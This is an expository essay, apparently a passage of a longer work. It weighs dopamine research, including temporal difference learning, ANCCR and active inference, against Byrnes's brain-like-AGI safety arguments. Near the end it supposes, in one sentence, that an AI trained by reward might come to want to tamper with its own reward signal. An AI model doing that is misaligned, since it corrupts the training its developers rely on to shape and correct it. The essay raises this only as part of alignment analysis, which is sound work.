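Byrnes says he is very sure about the innate detectors and learned predictors in his sketch, fairly comfortable with the shifts of attention, and much less sure about the specific circuits for sympathy and approval, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the signal for thinking about a person is, but his first guess is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He also says evolution could just as well have used two, three or seven circuits for the behavior he attributes to one. The third version of the paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*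 (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle.

The theory predicts that people who are hard to excite should care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong signals such as eye contact would activate their circuit. Byrnes hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong test, since other things affect both traits. A more direct approach would be to find an innate face detector in the brainstem, trace where its signals go, and study each destination in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make that much easier, and Byrnes thinks researchers could have one within years.

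Marblestone is more cautious about the timetable. He writes in *Asterisk* that Byrnes hasn't fully worked out either the biology or the algorithms, and that testing the details without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He expects the work to need very large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and to take more than a few years even with these. He also warns that a method that steers a human brain might not work on a superintelligence.

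## Does dopamine signal errors in predicting reward?

To improve, a Thought Assessor needs something to strengthen or weaken its connections after a wrong prediction. In Byrnes's account, dopamine does this. Neuroscientists have mostly studied predictions of reward. Since the 1990s, their leading theory has been that brief changes in dopamine release signal reward prediction errors, and that the brain learns from these errors through temporal difference learning. The theory has always had exceptions, and it has had a serious rival since 2022.

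### The error at each moment

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning in the 1980s. It corrects estimates in the same way as Ana corrected hers of the noodle bar, but at every moment instead of only when the meal arrives:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The current value is the total future reward the learner expects from its present situation, and the next value is the total it expects one step later. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner changes the current value by a fraction of the error.

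Suppose a thirsty mouse hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice with a reward value of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 1 (so delays don't matter), and all values start at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so we can treat the value of the moment before it as always zero. The prediction error at the tone is the tone's current value, and the error at the juice is 1 minus that value.

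| Trial | Value of the tone | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The prediction error moves from the juice to the tone. When the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error is negative and the tone loses half its value.

This example treats the wait between tone and juice as a single situation. A learner could instead give each moment of the wait its own value. Value would then spread backwards from the juice, as it did from Ana's lunch to the street corner, and over many trials the error would shift gradually from the juice towards the tone. Several experiments have looked for this gradual shift.

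### The classic evidence

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the formula with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons fitted it, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). These neurons fired more after unexpected rewards and after cues that predicted reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and didn't respond to fully expected rewards. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in several species and with several recording methods.

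Those recordings show a correlation. To test whether dopamine causes learning, experimenters used an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then turns on a tone together with the light and gives the same food. The rat learns little about the tone, because the light already predicts the food:

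error = food − (value of light + value of tone) = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated this procedure, but used optogenetics to stimulate the rats' dopamine neurons when the reward arrived. The rats now learned about the added cue, as expected if the stimulation acted as an artificial error. Other experimenters found that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons acts like a negative error.

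Steinberg's experiment is good evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but weaker evidence that natural dopamine release signals an error in predicting reward. A signal that made the rat pay more attention to the reward, or learn faster from it, might also have overcome the blocking.

The theory has also needed revision. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the classic model predicts no error in that case. Temporal difference theorists replied that value might climb increasingly steeply near a goal, so that each step brings a small positive error. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak, but a theory that can be adjusted so easily to fit a surprising result makes fewer firm predictions.

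### Looking back from the reward

The main rival starts from the reward and works backwards. Its name is "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR, pronounced "anchor". Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. An animal that learns in this way does the following:

1. It experiences a meaningful event. Some events, such as a taste of sugar, are meaningful innately.
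2. It looks back in memory and updates its estimate of how often each cue comes before that kind of event.
3. It compares this with how often the cue occurs anyway. A humming refrigerator precedes every meal in the kitchen, but it precedes everything else there too.
4. It converts the backward estimate into a forward prediction of how often the event follows the cue.
5. It combines the backward and forward results into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of the event and then learns the delay between them.
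6. The cue has now become meaningful itself, so the animal begins to look for the causes of the cue.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose Ana has had a very good lunch on 20 of the past 100 days, and smelled frying garlic beforehand on 16 of those 20. She smelled garlic on 40 of the 100 days. If she looks back from a good lunch, the probability that she smelled garlic beforehand is 16/20, or 0.8, which is twice the usual rate of 0.4. If she looks forward from the smell of garlic, the probability of a good lunch is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.4, which matches the 16 good lunches in 40 garlic days.

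In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, adjusted for causes the animal already knows. Under ordinary conditions, this signal looks much like a reward prediction error. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that ANCCR reproduces blocking, unblocking, and the effects of reward size and probability. They concluded that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only under conditions where the two theories predict similar signals.

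### Tests where the theories disagree

The team therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In mice, they used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region at the bottom of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. The table lists six of the tests. A "dip" is a brief fall in dopamine below its usual level.

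| What happened to the mouse | Temporal difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its first sugar water arrived in unannounced drops, 12 seconds apart on average | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| An unannounced drop came after a longer gap than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from tone to sugar went from 3 to 9 seconds for good | Smaller response to the tone, and a dip at 3 seconds | Little change, and no dip | No significant change, and no dip |
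| The sugar stopped coming | Response to the tone disappears as the mouse stops licking | Response outlasts the licking | Outlasted the licking |
| A tone sounded during the wait for an earlier tone's reward | A dip | A smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive |
| Two cues came in sequence, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward | No learned behavior | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

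The team also checked whether the error moved gradually back in time from the reward to the tone. They found no sign of this, only that the response to the tone grew.

The first result in the table is especially hard for temporal difference learning to explain. A reward is most surprising when the animal has no reason to expect it, so the dopamine response should be largest at the start. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the result can't be explained by their being slow to discover that they liked sugar. The last result is almost as hard to explain, because suppressing the dopamine should have removed the signal that carries learning back to the first cue.

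Other results depend on details that the theory leaves open. For example, if a mouse discounts future rewards by 1% per second, six more seconds of delay lower the value of the tone by only about 6%, which would be hard to detect. Temporal difference learning also doesn't specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, or states. Jeong and colleagues tested conventional assumptions and concede that they can't rule out every possible set of states. They regard this freedom as a fault in the theory, which they say is currently unfalsifiable.

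In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a defender of the older theory argues that the new one does not replace it, and that Jeong's team tested only simple members of a broad class of models. The defender also describes a 2020 experiment from his or her own laboratory, in which mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward and the researchers sometimes teleported them. A jump towards the reward produced a brief rise in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and a jump away from it produced a brief fall. The formula predicts this because the next value suddenly differs from the current one. Jeong's team had reported that ANCCR reproduces the result, but the defender examined the output of their code and disagrees.

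The essay also cites the success of temporal difference methods in artificial intelligence, such as a program from the 1990s that played backgammon at human level. This success shows that the method is practical, but it is little evidence about which practical method the brain uses.

### Extra rewards, with and without a cue

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found two conditions that are equivalent under ANCCR but not under some temporal difference models. They first trained 30 thirsty mice with two odors. Odor A came on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. Odor B came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water. Nothing happened on the other 40%.

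After five sessions, they divided the mice into groups. One group now got water without warning on 75% of the trials that had been blank. A second group got the same extra water, but a new odor, C, came before it. A third group continued as before.

Psychologists often measure how well a cue predicts a reward by its contingency:

contingency = P(reward with the cue) − P(reward without the cue)

The contingency for odor A was initially 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. The extra water raised the chance of reward on trials without odor A to 0.5, so the contingency fell to 0.25 in both groups that received it. Looking back from a reward doesn't distinguish these groups either, since odor A preceded half of all rewards in each.

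Even so, the mice that got unannounced water licked much less in anticipation after odor A, while those whose extra water had its own odor licked as much as before. Dopamine responses to odor A fell in both groups, but much less in the second group.

Temporal difference learning can explain the contrast by the value of waiting. The error at odor A is the value just after the odor minus the value just before it. If water might arrive at any moment, waiting is already valuable, so the odor adds less. If an odor comes before every delivery of water, the water is always at least a few seconds away while the animal waits for an odor, so waiting is worth less and the error at odor A stays larger.

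Whether a model predicts this depends on how it represents the gap between trials. Qian and colleagues built four versions by hand. One did not represent the gap and predicted no change in either group, while another timed the gap perfectly and predicted a fall in both. The other two reproduced the observed pattern. The more accurate of these assumed that as the gap goes on, a mouse becomes more confident that the next trial is about to start. Mice that got unannounced water stopped licking after odor B and then slowly began again, which fits that assumption.

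The researchers also trained small artificial neural networks on the same odors and rewards, using temporal difference errors. Without being given a description of the gap, the networks developed a similar representation and showed the same drop in response to odor A. This partly answers the possible objection that the researchers kept trying sets of states until one worked. They also searched widely for a version of ANCCR that worked, trying about 21,000 combinations of its settings, but none gave the right pattern.

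This is a clear failure for ANCCR as it stood. But the study compared responses after the animals had finished learning, so it doesn't show how learning proceeds from one trial to the next. It also doesn't explain why responses to unannounced sugar grow, or how the mice learned while the experimenters were suppressing their dopamine.

### Learning from a tenth of the rewards

In February 2026, Burke, Taylor and colleagues, from the laboratory behind ANCCR, published *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone shortly before a drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day with about 60 seconds between them, and another had six with about 600 seconds between them. To measure how quickly the mice learned, the researchers counted how many trials passed before each mouse began to lick in response to the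 tone.

The mice that waited ten times as long learned in an average of 8.8 trials, compared with 94 for the others. Their dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials instead of 36. Three more groups had other intervals. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and does not include the few seconds each trial took.

| Time between trials | Trials to learn | Approximate total time |
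| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Except at the longest interval, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training however many rewards they received in it. Nine out of ten rewards in the 60-second group apparently taught the mice nothing extra. This is what we would expect if:

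learning per reward = constant × average time between rewards

The number of rewards in a session is the session's length divided by the time between rewards. Because learning per reward is proportional to the time between rewards, total learning depends only on total time. This rule breaks down when rewards are one hour apart, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

Everyone who has crammed for an exam has heard that spaced practice works better, so the direction of the effect is no surprise. The exact proportion is. The team therefore checked several simpler explanations:

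- **Fewer rewards a day.** Mice with 60-second gaps but only six trials a day had learned little after 40 trials, so neither a fresher appetite nor more nights of sleep per reward explains the effect.
- **More time in the apparatus.** Keeping such mice there for another 55 minutes after their last trial did not speed up their learning to anything like the 600-second group's rate.
- **Fewer sounds.** Playing a different, unrewarded tone about every minute during the long gaps made no difference. These mice learned in nine trials.
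- **Fewer rewards of any kind.** Mice that also got two drops of chocolate milk in each long gap learned in 12 trials. If all rewards counted equally, they should have needed about 27.

The time between rewards also mattered more than the time between tones. In another group, tones came every 60 seconds but sugar followed only half of them, so rewards were about two minutes apart. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as when sugar followed every tone. When sugar followed only 10% of tones, dopamine responses appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed when tones came ten minutes apart and sugar followed each one.

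ANCCR predicts this rule because Bayes' rule makes sense only if both sides of the calculation cover the same period. Suppose a mouse bases its estimates on roughly the last hour. It can update its backward estimate 60 times if a reward comes every minute but only six times if one comes every ten minutes, so each of those six updates must count ten times as much.

These results exclude any model in which each pairing of a cue and a reward produces a fixed amount of learning, including temporal difference learning with a fixed learning rate. Burke and colleagues also tested a version in which longer gaps make waiting less valuable and so increase the error at the tone. That version still took more total time to learn when rewards were further apart. Other theories hold that learning depends on the gap between trials relative to the delay before the reward. They are hard to reconcile with the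 results from the half-rewarded mice, because they predict that those mice need as many rewards as the others.

A temporal difference theorist can reasonably answer that the learning rate grows with the time between rewards, since the formula defines an error but not how much to learn from it. Burke's team tested a model with this adjustment. On their measure of fit, where lower is better, it scored 352.7, compared with 445.5 for the ordinary temporal difference model and 347.2 for ANCCR. The adjustment closed most of the gap, but the model still took somewhat longer to learn from widely spaced rewards and didn't reproduce the final size of the dopamine response. The researchers call the adjustment ad hoc because nothing in temporal difference learning explains why the learning rate should depend on the time between rewards, or why it should do so separately for sugar water and chocolate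 milk.

Another possible answer is that the brain replays a rewarded trial during the long gap and learns from each replay. If so, the brain should also have replayed the unrewarded tones, which should have interfered with learning, but the tones did not interfere. The theorist could reply that the brain preferentially replays rewarded events. Burke and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that replay triggered by reward would be very similar to retrospective learning.

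In the mice that got sugar half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but it began to dip when sugar failed to arrive only after about 107. Under the formula, the two should appear together, because a missing reward should produce a negative error once the tone has value. A theorist could reply that the mouse first learns that sugar will come and only later learns when. That would repair the model by borrowing an idea from ANCCR, in which timing is also learned second. According to The Transmitter's essay, however, ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dips are deeper when the missing reward was more likely.

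In their current forms, the standard temporal difference model fails to explain the speed of learning, and ANCCR fails to explain Qian's comparison of announced and unannounced rewards. A future theory may well keep an error signal and have how fast the animal learns from it depend on the time between rewards.

### Errors about things that don't matter

Both theories tie dopamine to reward or to events that reward has made important. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned without reward. The rats experienced pairs of neutral cues, with A followed by B and C followed by D.

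At first, all four cues produced similar dopamine peaks in the nucleus accumbens. The peaks shrank as the cues became familiar, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C. The researchers then reversed the order for five other rats. The responses to B and D returned immediately, although the cues were no less familiar.

The dopamine response also returned when the researchers swapped the second cues, so that A came before D. This suggests that the response depended on which cue the rat expected. If the rats had simply found every cue slightly rewarding, an ordinary reward prediction error would also have faded as they learned to predict B, but it should not have returned after the swap, because they still got a second cue.

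After the researchers paired B with food, rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex (a part of the frontal cortex just above the eyes) also went to the food port more often when they heard A than when they heard C. They had learned that A leads to B and that B leads to food, and connecting the two is a simple use of a world-model.

These results are compatible with the idea that dopamine signals prediction errors, but they suggest that those errors involve more than reward. Dudhabhate and Costa discuss this broader version favorably in their review, but Costa co-wrote both papers, so the review is not independent support.

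### A dial for learning

Another proposal is that dopamine controls how much an animal learns but not the direction of that learning. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, watched inexperienced mice learn that a tone came before sweetened water. The mice got better at preparing, by licking after the tone, and at reacting quickly when the water arrived.

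Temporal difference learning explains such improvement through value. The mouse learns that the tone is good, and this guides what it does. In policy learning, which many robots use, the learner adjusts its actions directly without first estimating how good each situation is. Coddington's model compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it expected to, and then roughly applies:

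change in behavior = dopamine signal × performance error

Suppose a mouse is slower than it expected. In this model, the performance error determines which way its behavior changes, and doubling the dopamine doubles the change. If dopamine were the error itself, more dopamine would instead make the mouse value the tone more highly.

In simulations, the model collected water faster when dopamine set the learning rate than when it carried the performance error. In nine real mice, differences in the first dopamine responses to water predicted how they behaved hundreds of trials later. The researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at realistic strengths and found several effects that fit their model but not value learning.

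In both Coddington's model and ANCCR, dopamine can regulate how much an animal learns. The models differ on what the animal is learning, and Burke and colleagues note that Coddington's model does not explain why the time between rewards matters so much. The experiment also used a task in which the mouse can improve by moving faster, and dopamine may do something different when the animal has to choose between options.

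### Different targets, different signals

Part of the disagreement may come from treating dopamine as a single signal. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons that connect to different regions differ in gene activity and in how they fire. Prediction errors are clearest in the neurons that connect to the nucleus accumbens and neighboring regions. Even in 1997, at least a fifth of the recorded neurons did not fit the prediction-error pattern.

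In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) recorded from the upper part of the striatum in mice over weeks of training. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the center. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days.

Some of the successful mice learned to respond to patterns on one side, say the left, and turned the wheel the other way whenever they saw no pattern there. They got the right-hand patterns correct just as often, so both sides predicted reward equally well. But in the outer part of the upper striatum, dopamine responded much more to patterns on the side they had learned than to the others. The dopamine signal behaved like a prediction error based on only some of the useful cues.

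In the inner part of the same region, dopamine barely responded to water at the start of training. It later responded to patterns on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and only if the mouse had learned to use them. Two researchers recording a few millimeters apart could reach different conclusions.

### Byrnes's account and its correction

Byrnes expected variation like this. In 2021 he published *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, which proposes three kinds of dopamine signal and compares them to a teacher's feedback on a test. An error about reward for the whole animal is like an overall grade. An error about one skill, such as smooth movement, is like a separate grade for each page. A signal that trains a particular reaction is like the correct answer to a question. For instance, if something hits an animal on the head, circuits in the brainstem can determine afterwards that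 it should have flinched.

In January 2023 he added a notice that the article "has important errors". He still believed it contained a good deal of truth, and said most of his changes concerned which parts of the brain do what. His later account, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024), also has a list of corrections, where he writes that he had been "really confused about lots of things" in 2022 and that much of his discussion of anatomy was wrong. He also removed most of an argument based on the diversity of dopamine neurons, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that one experiment he relied on had another explanation.

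The revised account keeps the main idea. It holds that most of the striatum predicts whether the current thought or plan is good or bad, while smaller areas contain dozens to hundreds of Thought Assessors for reactions such as freezing or releasing stress hormones. In this account, dopamine neurons supply the training signals for both. As support, Byrnes cites dopamine neurons that fire when something unpleasant happens. This fits the account because a mouse that freezes in terror should strengthen its prediction of freezing. Four of the five regions these neurons connect to are where he expects such Thought Assessors to be. He acknowledges that he has no very solid evidence either way.

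He also thinks the brain predicts something closer to the next reward than to the sum of all future rewards, which is the textbook formula for value. You don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, although the summed pain would be twice as large.

His version also doesn't need the error to move gradually back in time from the reward. Suppose Ana is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. She keeps the thought of putting it on in mind while she climbs the stairs and opens the drawer. When the sweater feels good, her brain can connect that pleasure to the thought in a single step. This would fit with Jeong and colleagues finding no gradual shift. He still has to explain why the response to unannounced sugar grows, and why learning from each reward depends on the time since the last one.

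Byrnes could accept ANCCR without giving up his claim about innate drives, because ANCCR also begins with innately meaningful events. The work of Costa and colleagues challenges a different part of his account, his 2021 claim that dopamine has nothing to do with how the brain builds its world-model by learning to predict its own inputs. In their rats, dopamine responded to plain facts about which cue follows which. They measured it in the striatum, so the cortex may still learn such facts without dopamine. But an engineer who copied this signal as a pure reward channel would find other information mixed in with the reward.

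## Does the brain have a reward function in the sense the arguments need?

It is easy to run three questions about reward together:

- What does dopamine signal?
- Does some innate signal train the brain to value one thing over another?
- Do all of a person's desires come from that signal?

Most dopamine experiments test only what dopamine signals. The safety arguments depend much more on whether all desires have an innate source.

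*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) treats reward as part of the problem a learner faces. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new situation and a reward. The learner's policy is its probability of taking each action in each situation, and the learner looks for a policy that will earn as much reward as possible. Temporal difference learning is one of several methods for finding such a policy. If an animal uses another method, it may still find the same things rewarding.

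Suppose Ana tries a bun from a new bakery, expecting no reward, and an innate taste circuit gives it a reward of 8. If dopamine carries the prediction error and her learning rate is 0.5, a dopamine signal of 8 raises her estimate of the bakery from 0 to 4. If dopamine instead sets the learning rate, some other signal carries the error of 8, and a dopamine signal of 0.5 also raises her estimate to 4. The two theories disagree about what dopamine does, but in both, Ana learns to value the bakery because of a reward from an innate circuit. We can't tell from either theory whether her wish to clear her debt also began in such a circuit.

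Even proof that dopamine signals reward prediction errors would not settle whether the brain has a reward function in the sense the arguments need, because the prediction-error formula doesn't specify what computes the reward. The brain also may not have a single reward function, since the specialized training signals that Marblestone describes in Asterisk might each train a different part of the cortex.

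### A modest definition

Byrnes thinks the brain clearly does model-based reinforcement learning in a modest sense. His example in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* (revised 2026) is a child who touches a hot stove and probably won't do it again. The child also thinks of touching the stove as bad and uses his knowledge of the world to avoid it. Byrnes accepts that the brain probably wouldn't meet a textbook definition. Textbooks often assume that reward depends only on the situation and the action, whereas he thinks reward in the brain also depends on what the animal is thinking.

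Hardly anyone would deny that people learn in this modest sense. But the stove example shows only that pain can train a child, and the same child could also have desires that no reward trained.

Byrnes's own model also gives learned valuations a lot of independence. The Steering Subsystem can accept the striatum's guess about how good a thought is, override it, or mix it with a calculation of its own:

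final valuation = (1 − w) × learned guess + w × innate calculation

When w is 0, the innate circuits pass the guess along unchanged. A reader asked Byrnes whether, in that case, all the information guiding a person's thoughts comes from the learned parts of the brain, and he answered "basically yes".

Byrnes includes the override partly because of an experiment in which rats learned that a lever came with a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats recoiled from the lever. But when researchers made them short of salt for the first time, they rushed towards it before they had tasted salt while short of it. In his account, the learned guess was still that the lever was bad, but a Thought Assessor predicted the taste of salt and an innate circuit responded to the body's need for it. If the guess was −6, the innate calculation was +8 and w was 0.75, the final valuation would be 4.5.

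When Byrnes traces a desire to an innate drive, he may mean that the drive is acting now, as in the rats, or only that it trained the desire years ago. To copy a desire of the second kind, an engineer would need to know the person's history as well as the drive.

### Can goals appear without reward?

Byrnes argues from AI that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random and never start fighting for justice. MuZero learns to predict the rewards that follow from its moves, and searches for moves that lead to high totals. With a constant reward of zero, it would learn to predict zero for everything, so no plan would score higher than another. MuZero also learns from its own past choices, so it might drift into a fixed habit, but the habit would serve no purpose.

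Anyone could check this by running the program. But to apply it to people, Byrnes has to assume that the brain, like MuZero, has one channel through which all goals enter, and that is most of what he is trying to show.

Sensorimotor AI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a virtual zebrafish that makes the argument harder to apply. Reece Keller of Carnegie Mellon University gave the fish a single objective based on its own model of the world, with no external reward. The virtual fish reproduced the behavior of real zebrafish and predicted activity across their brains without training on neural data.

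Byrnes could reply that such an objective is itself a reward, much like curiosity, and that seems fair. But if every objective counts as a reward, the MuZero argument shows only that a system with no objective has no goals. The objective could then come from the cortex's own predictions instead of the hypothalamus or brainstem. This is a bigger problem for Byrnes's claims about anatomy than for his worry about safety, since nothing suggests that an objective like the fish's would produce compassion.

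Byrnes's philosophical argument, that a cortex can't get an "ought" just by predicting its inputs, relies on Hume's law. This principle says that statements about what is never imply, by themselves, a statement about what ought to be. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts it.

Even if the law is true, it is about logical deduction, whereas a brain is a physical system. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without deducing that the room ought to be warm. Similarly, a prediction in the cortex could cause an action if the right connections linked it to the muscles. Like the argument from MuZero, Byrnes's argument assumes a particular kind of learner. It works only if predictions can't cause actions until they have been rewarded.

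His argument from rodents does not show that every desire comes from innate signals. The circuits that researchers have found in the hypothalamus are real evidence that such signals train an animal's valuations, because mice learn to avoid places where researchers switch on their isolation neurons. But they are much weaker evidence that all desires come from these signals, since even a hundred innate drives would not rule out a desire with another source.

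### Acting to make predictions come true

The main rival to reward-based accounts is active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. In this theory, predictions do move the body. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, review the theory, which would explain Ana raising her arm roughly as follows:

1. Her brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm.
2. Stretch receptors in her muscles report that the arm is still down.
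3. Reflexes change the tension in her muscles until the sensations match the prediction.

In one simulation, an agent had a built-in expectation that a series of points would attract its finger. It fulfilled that expectation by producing something like handwriting, a string of j's and a's, without receiving any reward.

Planning requires more than reflexes. The agent imagines several plans and favors the one with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts. Risk measures how far the expected outcomes are from the outcomes the agent prefers. Ambiguity measures how poorly its observations would reveal what is going on, so the agent also has a reason to seek information. A "preference" here is a prior expectation: the agent expects to end up with the outcomes it prefers. For each outcome, let p be the probability the agent expects under a plan and q the probability it prefers:

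risk = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all outcomes

Suppose Ana prefers a good meal with 90% probability and a bad one with 10% probability, and three restaurants are equally ambiguous.

| Chance of a good meal | Risk |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.11 |

Ana chooses the restaurant that is good 80% of the time, because its odds are closest to her preferred ones. An agent that maximized reward would choose the one that is always good. This difference between the theories disappears if Ana's preferred probability of a good meal is 99%, because the certain restaurant then has a risk of 0.01 and the 80% one has a risk of 0.43.

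Rewards also translate easily into preferences. If the preferred probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, two outcomes with rewards of 2.2 and 0 have preferred probabilities of 90% and 10%. Friston and Parr acknowledge that this is circular, because we can either say that a reward motivates behavior or define a reward as whatever outcome the most plausible behavior would achieve.

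The accounts differ more clearly about dopamine. Friston and Parr think it signals precision, meaning the brain's confidence in its current plan.

| Situation | Dopamine as reward prediction error | Dopamine as confidence in a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unexpected reward arrives | Rises | Rises, because the plan seems to be working |
| An outcome is worse than expected | Falls | Falls, because the plan seems to be failing |
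| A cue brings no reward but helps the animal choose what to do | Changes only if the cue changes the reward it expects | Rises |
| A person with Parkinson's disease takes medication that restores dopamine | No prediction about movement before new learning | Movement improves at once, because movement plans become more precise |

Friston and Parr cite earlier research in which cues that narrowed down what to do triggered dopamine release, even though they brought no reward. That fits their account, but a useful cue often raises the reward an animal can expect, which also raises the reward prediction error. A better test would use information that helps the animal choose between two plans without raising the reward it expects from either one.

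The Parkinson's example is stronger. Patients move more easily after medication before they have had time to learn anything, and a theory purely about learning can't explain that. But dopamine could both teach through brief changes and affect movement directly, and many neuroscientists who accept reward prediction errors think it does. Friston and Parr also give dopamine several roles depending on where it acts, and link precision to the rate of learning, which brings their account close to Coddington's.

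In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes objects to the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, because he doesn't think it makes a substantive claim that could be true or false. He doesn't object to the hypothesis that the cortex approximates Bayesian inference, because that could be either. Friston and Parr partly confirm his view of the principle. They write that anything with characteristic states can be described as if it were doing predictive coding, and that researchers should ask how a brain does it, not whether it does.

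*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends active inference by arguing that it at least makes clear what a goal is. The agent has a belief about the future and plans to fulfil it, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward is not the agent's goal. *The utilitarian brain* (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that reducing all utility to free energy would require unrealistic assumptions, and proposes a framework that lets experimenters compare how much information and reward each contribute to behavior.

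The safety arguments depend most on where the prior preferences come from. If evolution built them in, an innate expectation of being warm and fed has the same effect as an innate reward for warmth and food, and Byrnes's argument would need little change except in its terms. But an agent could also come to prefer whatever it has often experienced. It would then acquire some goals that no innate drive had trained, and an engineer who copied only its innate preferences would miss those goals.

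### Why Ana avoids heroin

Ana has never taken heroin and would refuse a free dose, even though it would set off a very large response in her reward circuits. Researchers who agree that the brain learns from reward can still disagree about whether that response or her refusal reflects her values.

If a person's values are in the reward circuit, then someone who has never tried heroin values it without knowing it. Few people would accept that about themselves. An engineer who took this view of an AI would treat the reward function as a complete statement of what the AI should want. Any mistake in the function, such as a reward for something the engineer never thought of, would be a mistake in the AI's values.

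Another answer is that her values are in her learned value estimates. In Byrnes's model, a Thought Assessor learns from signals it has received, so reading that heroin is pleasant changes it very little. Thoughts of losing her friends and her job already feel bad, so the plan to take heroin feels bad too. On this view, engineers would have to control an AI's experiences as well as its reward function. They could also inspect its value estimates or change them directly. For instance, they might get the AI to think about human welfare and then strengthen the connections from whatever concepts were active. They wouldn't have to search for the concept, but they would still have to check that the AI was thinking of the one they intended.

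Addiction makes it hard to equate a person's values with whatever her brain has learned to pursue. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) write that addicts can want a drug intensely without enjoying it or expecting to. Addicts may keep taking it even though they know they will lose their family and most of what makes life worth living as a result. Fear of withdrawal doesn't fully explain this, since people often relapse long after withdrawal is over, and cocaine is as addictive as other drugs although its withdrawal symptoms are relatively mild. An addict's brain might learn to value heroin very highly while she still wishes she didn't want it.

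Value estimates also depend on how a learner behaves. Jensen illustrates this with a simulated grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent loses 100 points for falling off, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for every other step. The squares beside the cliff, even those near the goal, have a low value for an agent that wanders at random, because it often falls, but a high value for an agent that has learned the best route. The rewards are identical for both agents, so the reward function alone doesn't determine each square's value.

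Some people therefore locate Ana's values in her learned habits of thought and action. She avoids heroin because of what her brain has reinforced so far, even though her reward circuit would reinforce taking it if she tried it. Turner describes reward similarly in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Rewarding an AI for picking up trash may strengthen its routines for recognizing trash, seeking it and putting it away, without making it value the reward signal. On this view, engineers should think of a reward function as a training schedule. They would have to judge an AI by the habits it had learned, since the same rewards in a different order might have produced different values. Its good habits might also be fragile, because an AI that had never tampered with its own reward might start wanting to once it tried.

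This answer fits a learner that mainly repeats what worked before. It fits a planner like MuZero less well, because MuZero looks for high predicted reward, including in states it has never visited. People both repeat what worked and plan. There is also some evidence that habits can grow with little input from reward. The Transmitter's *Reward system* reports that dopamine neurons that respond to movement push a mouse's choices towards its routine.

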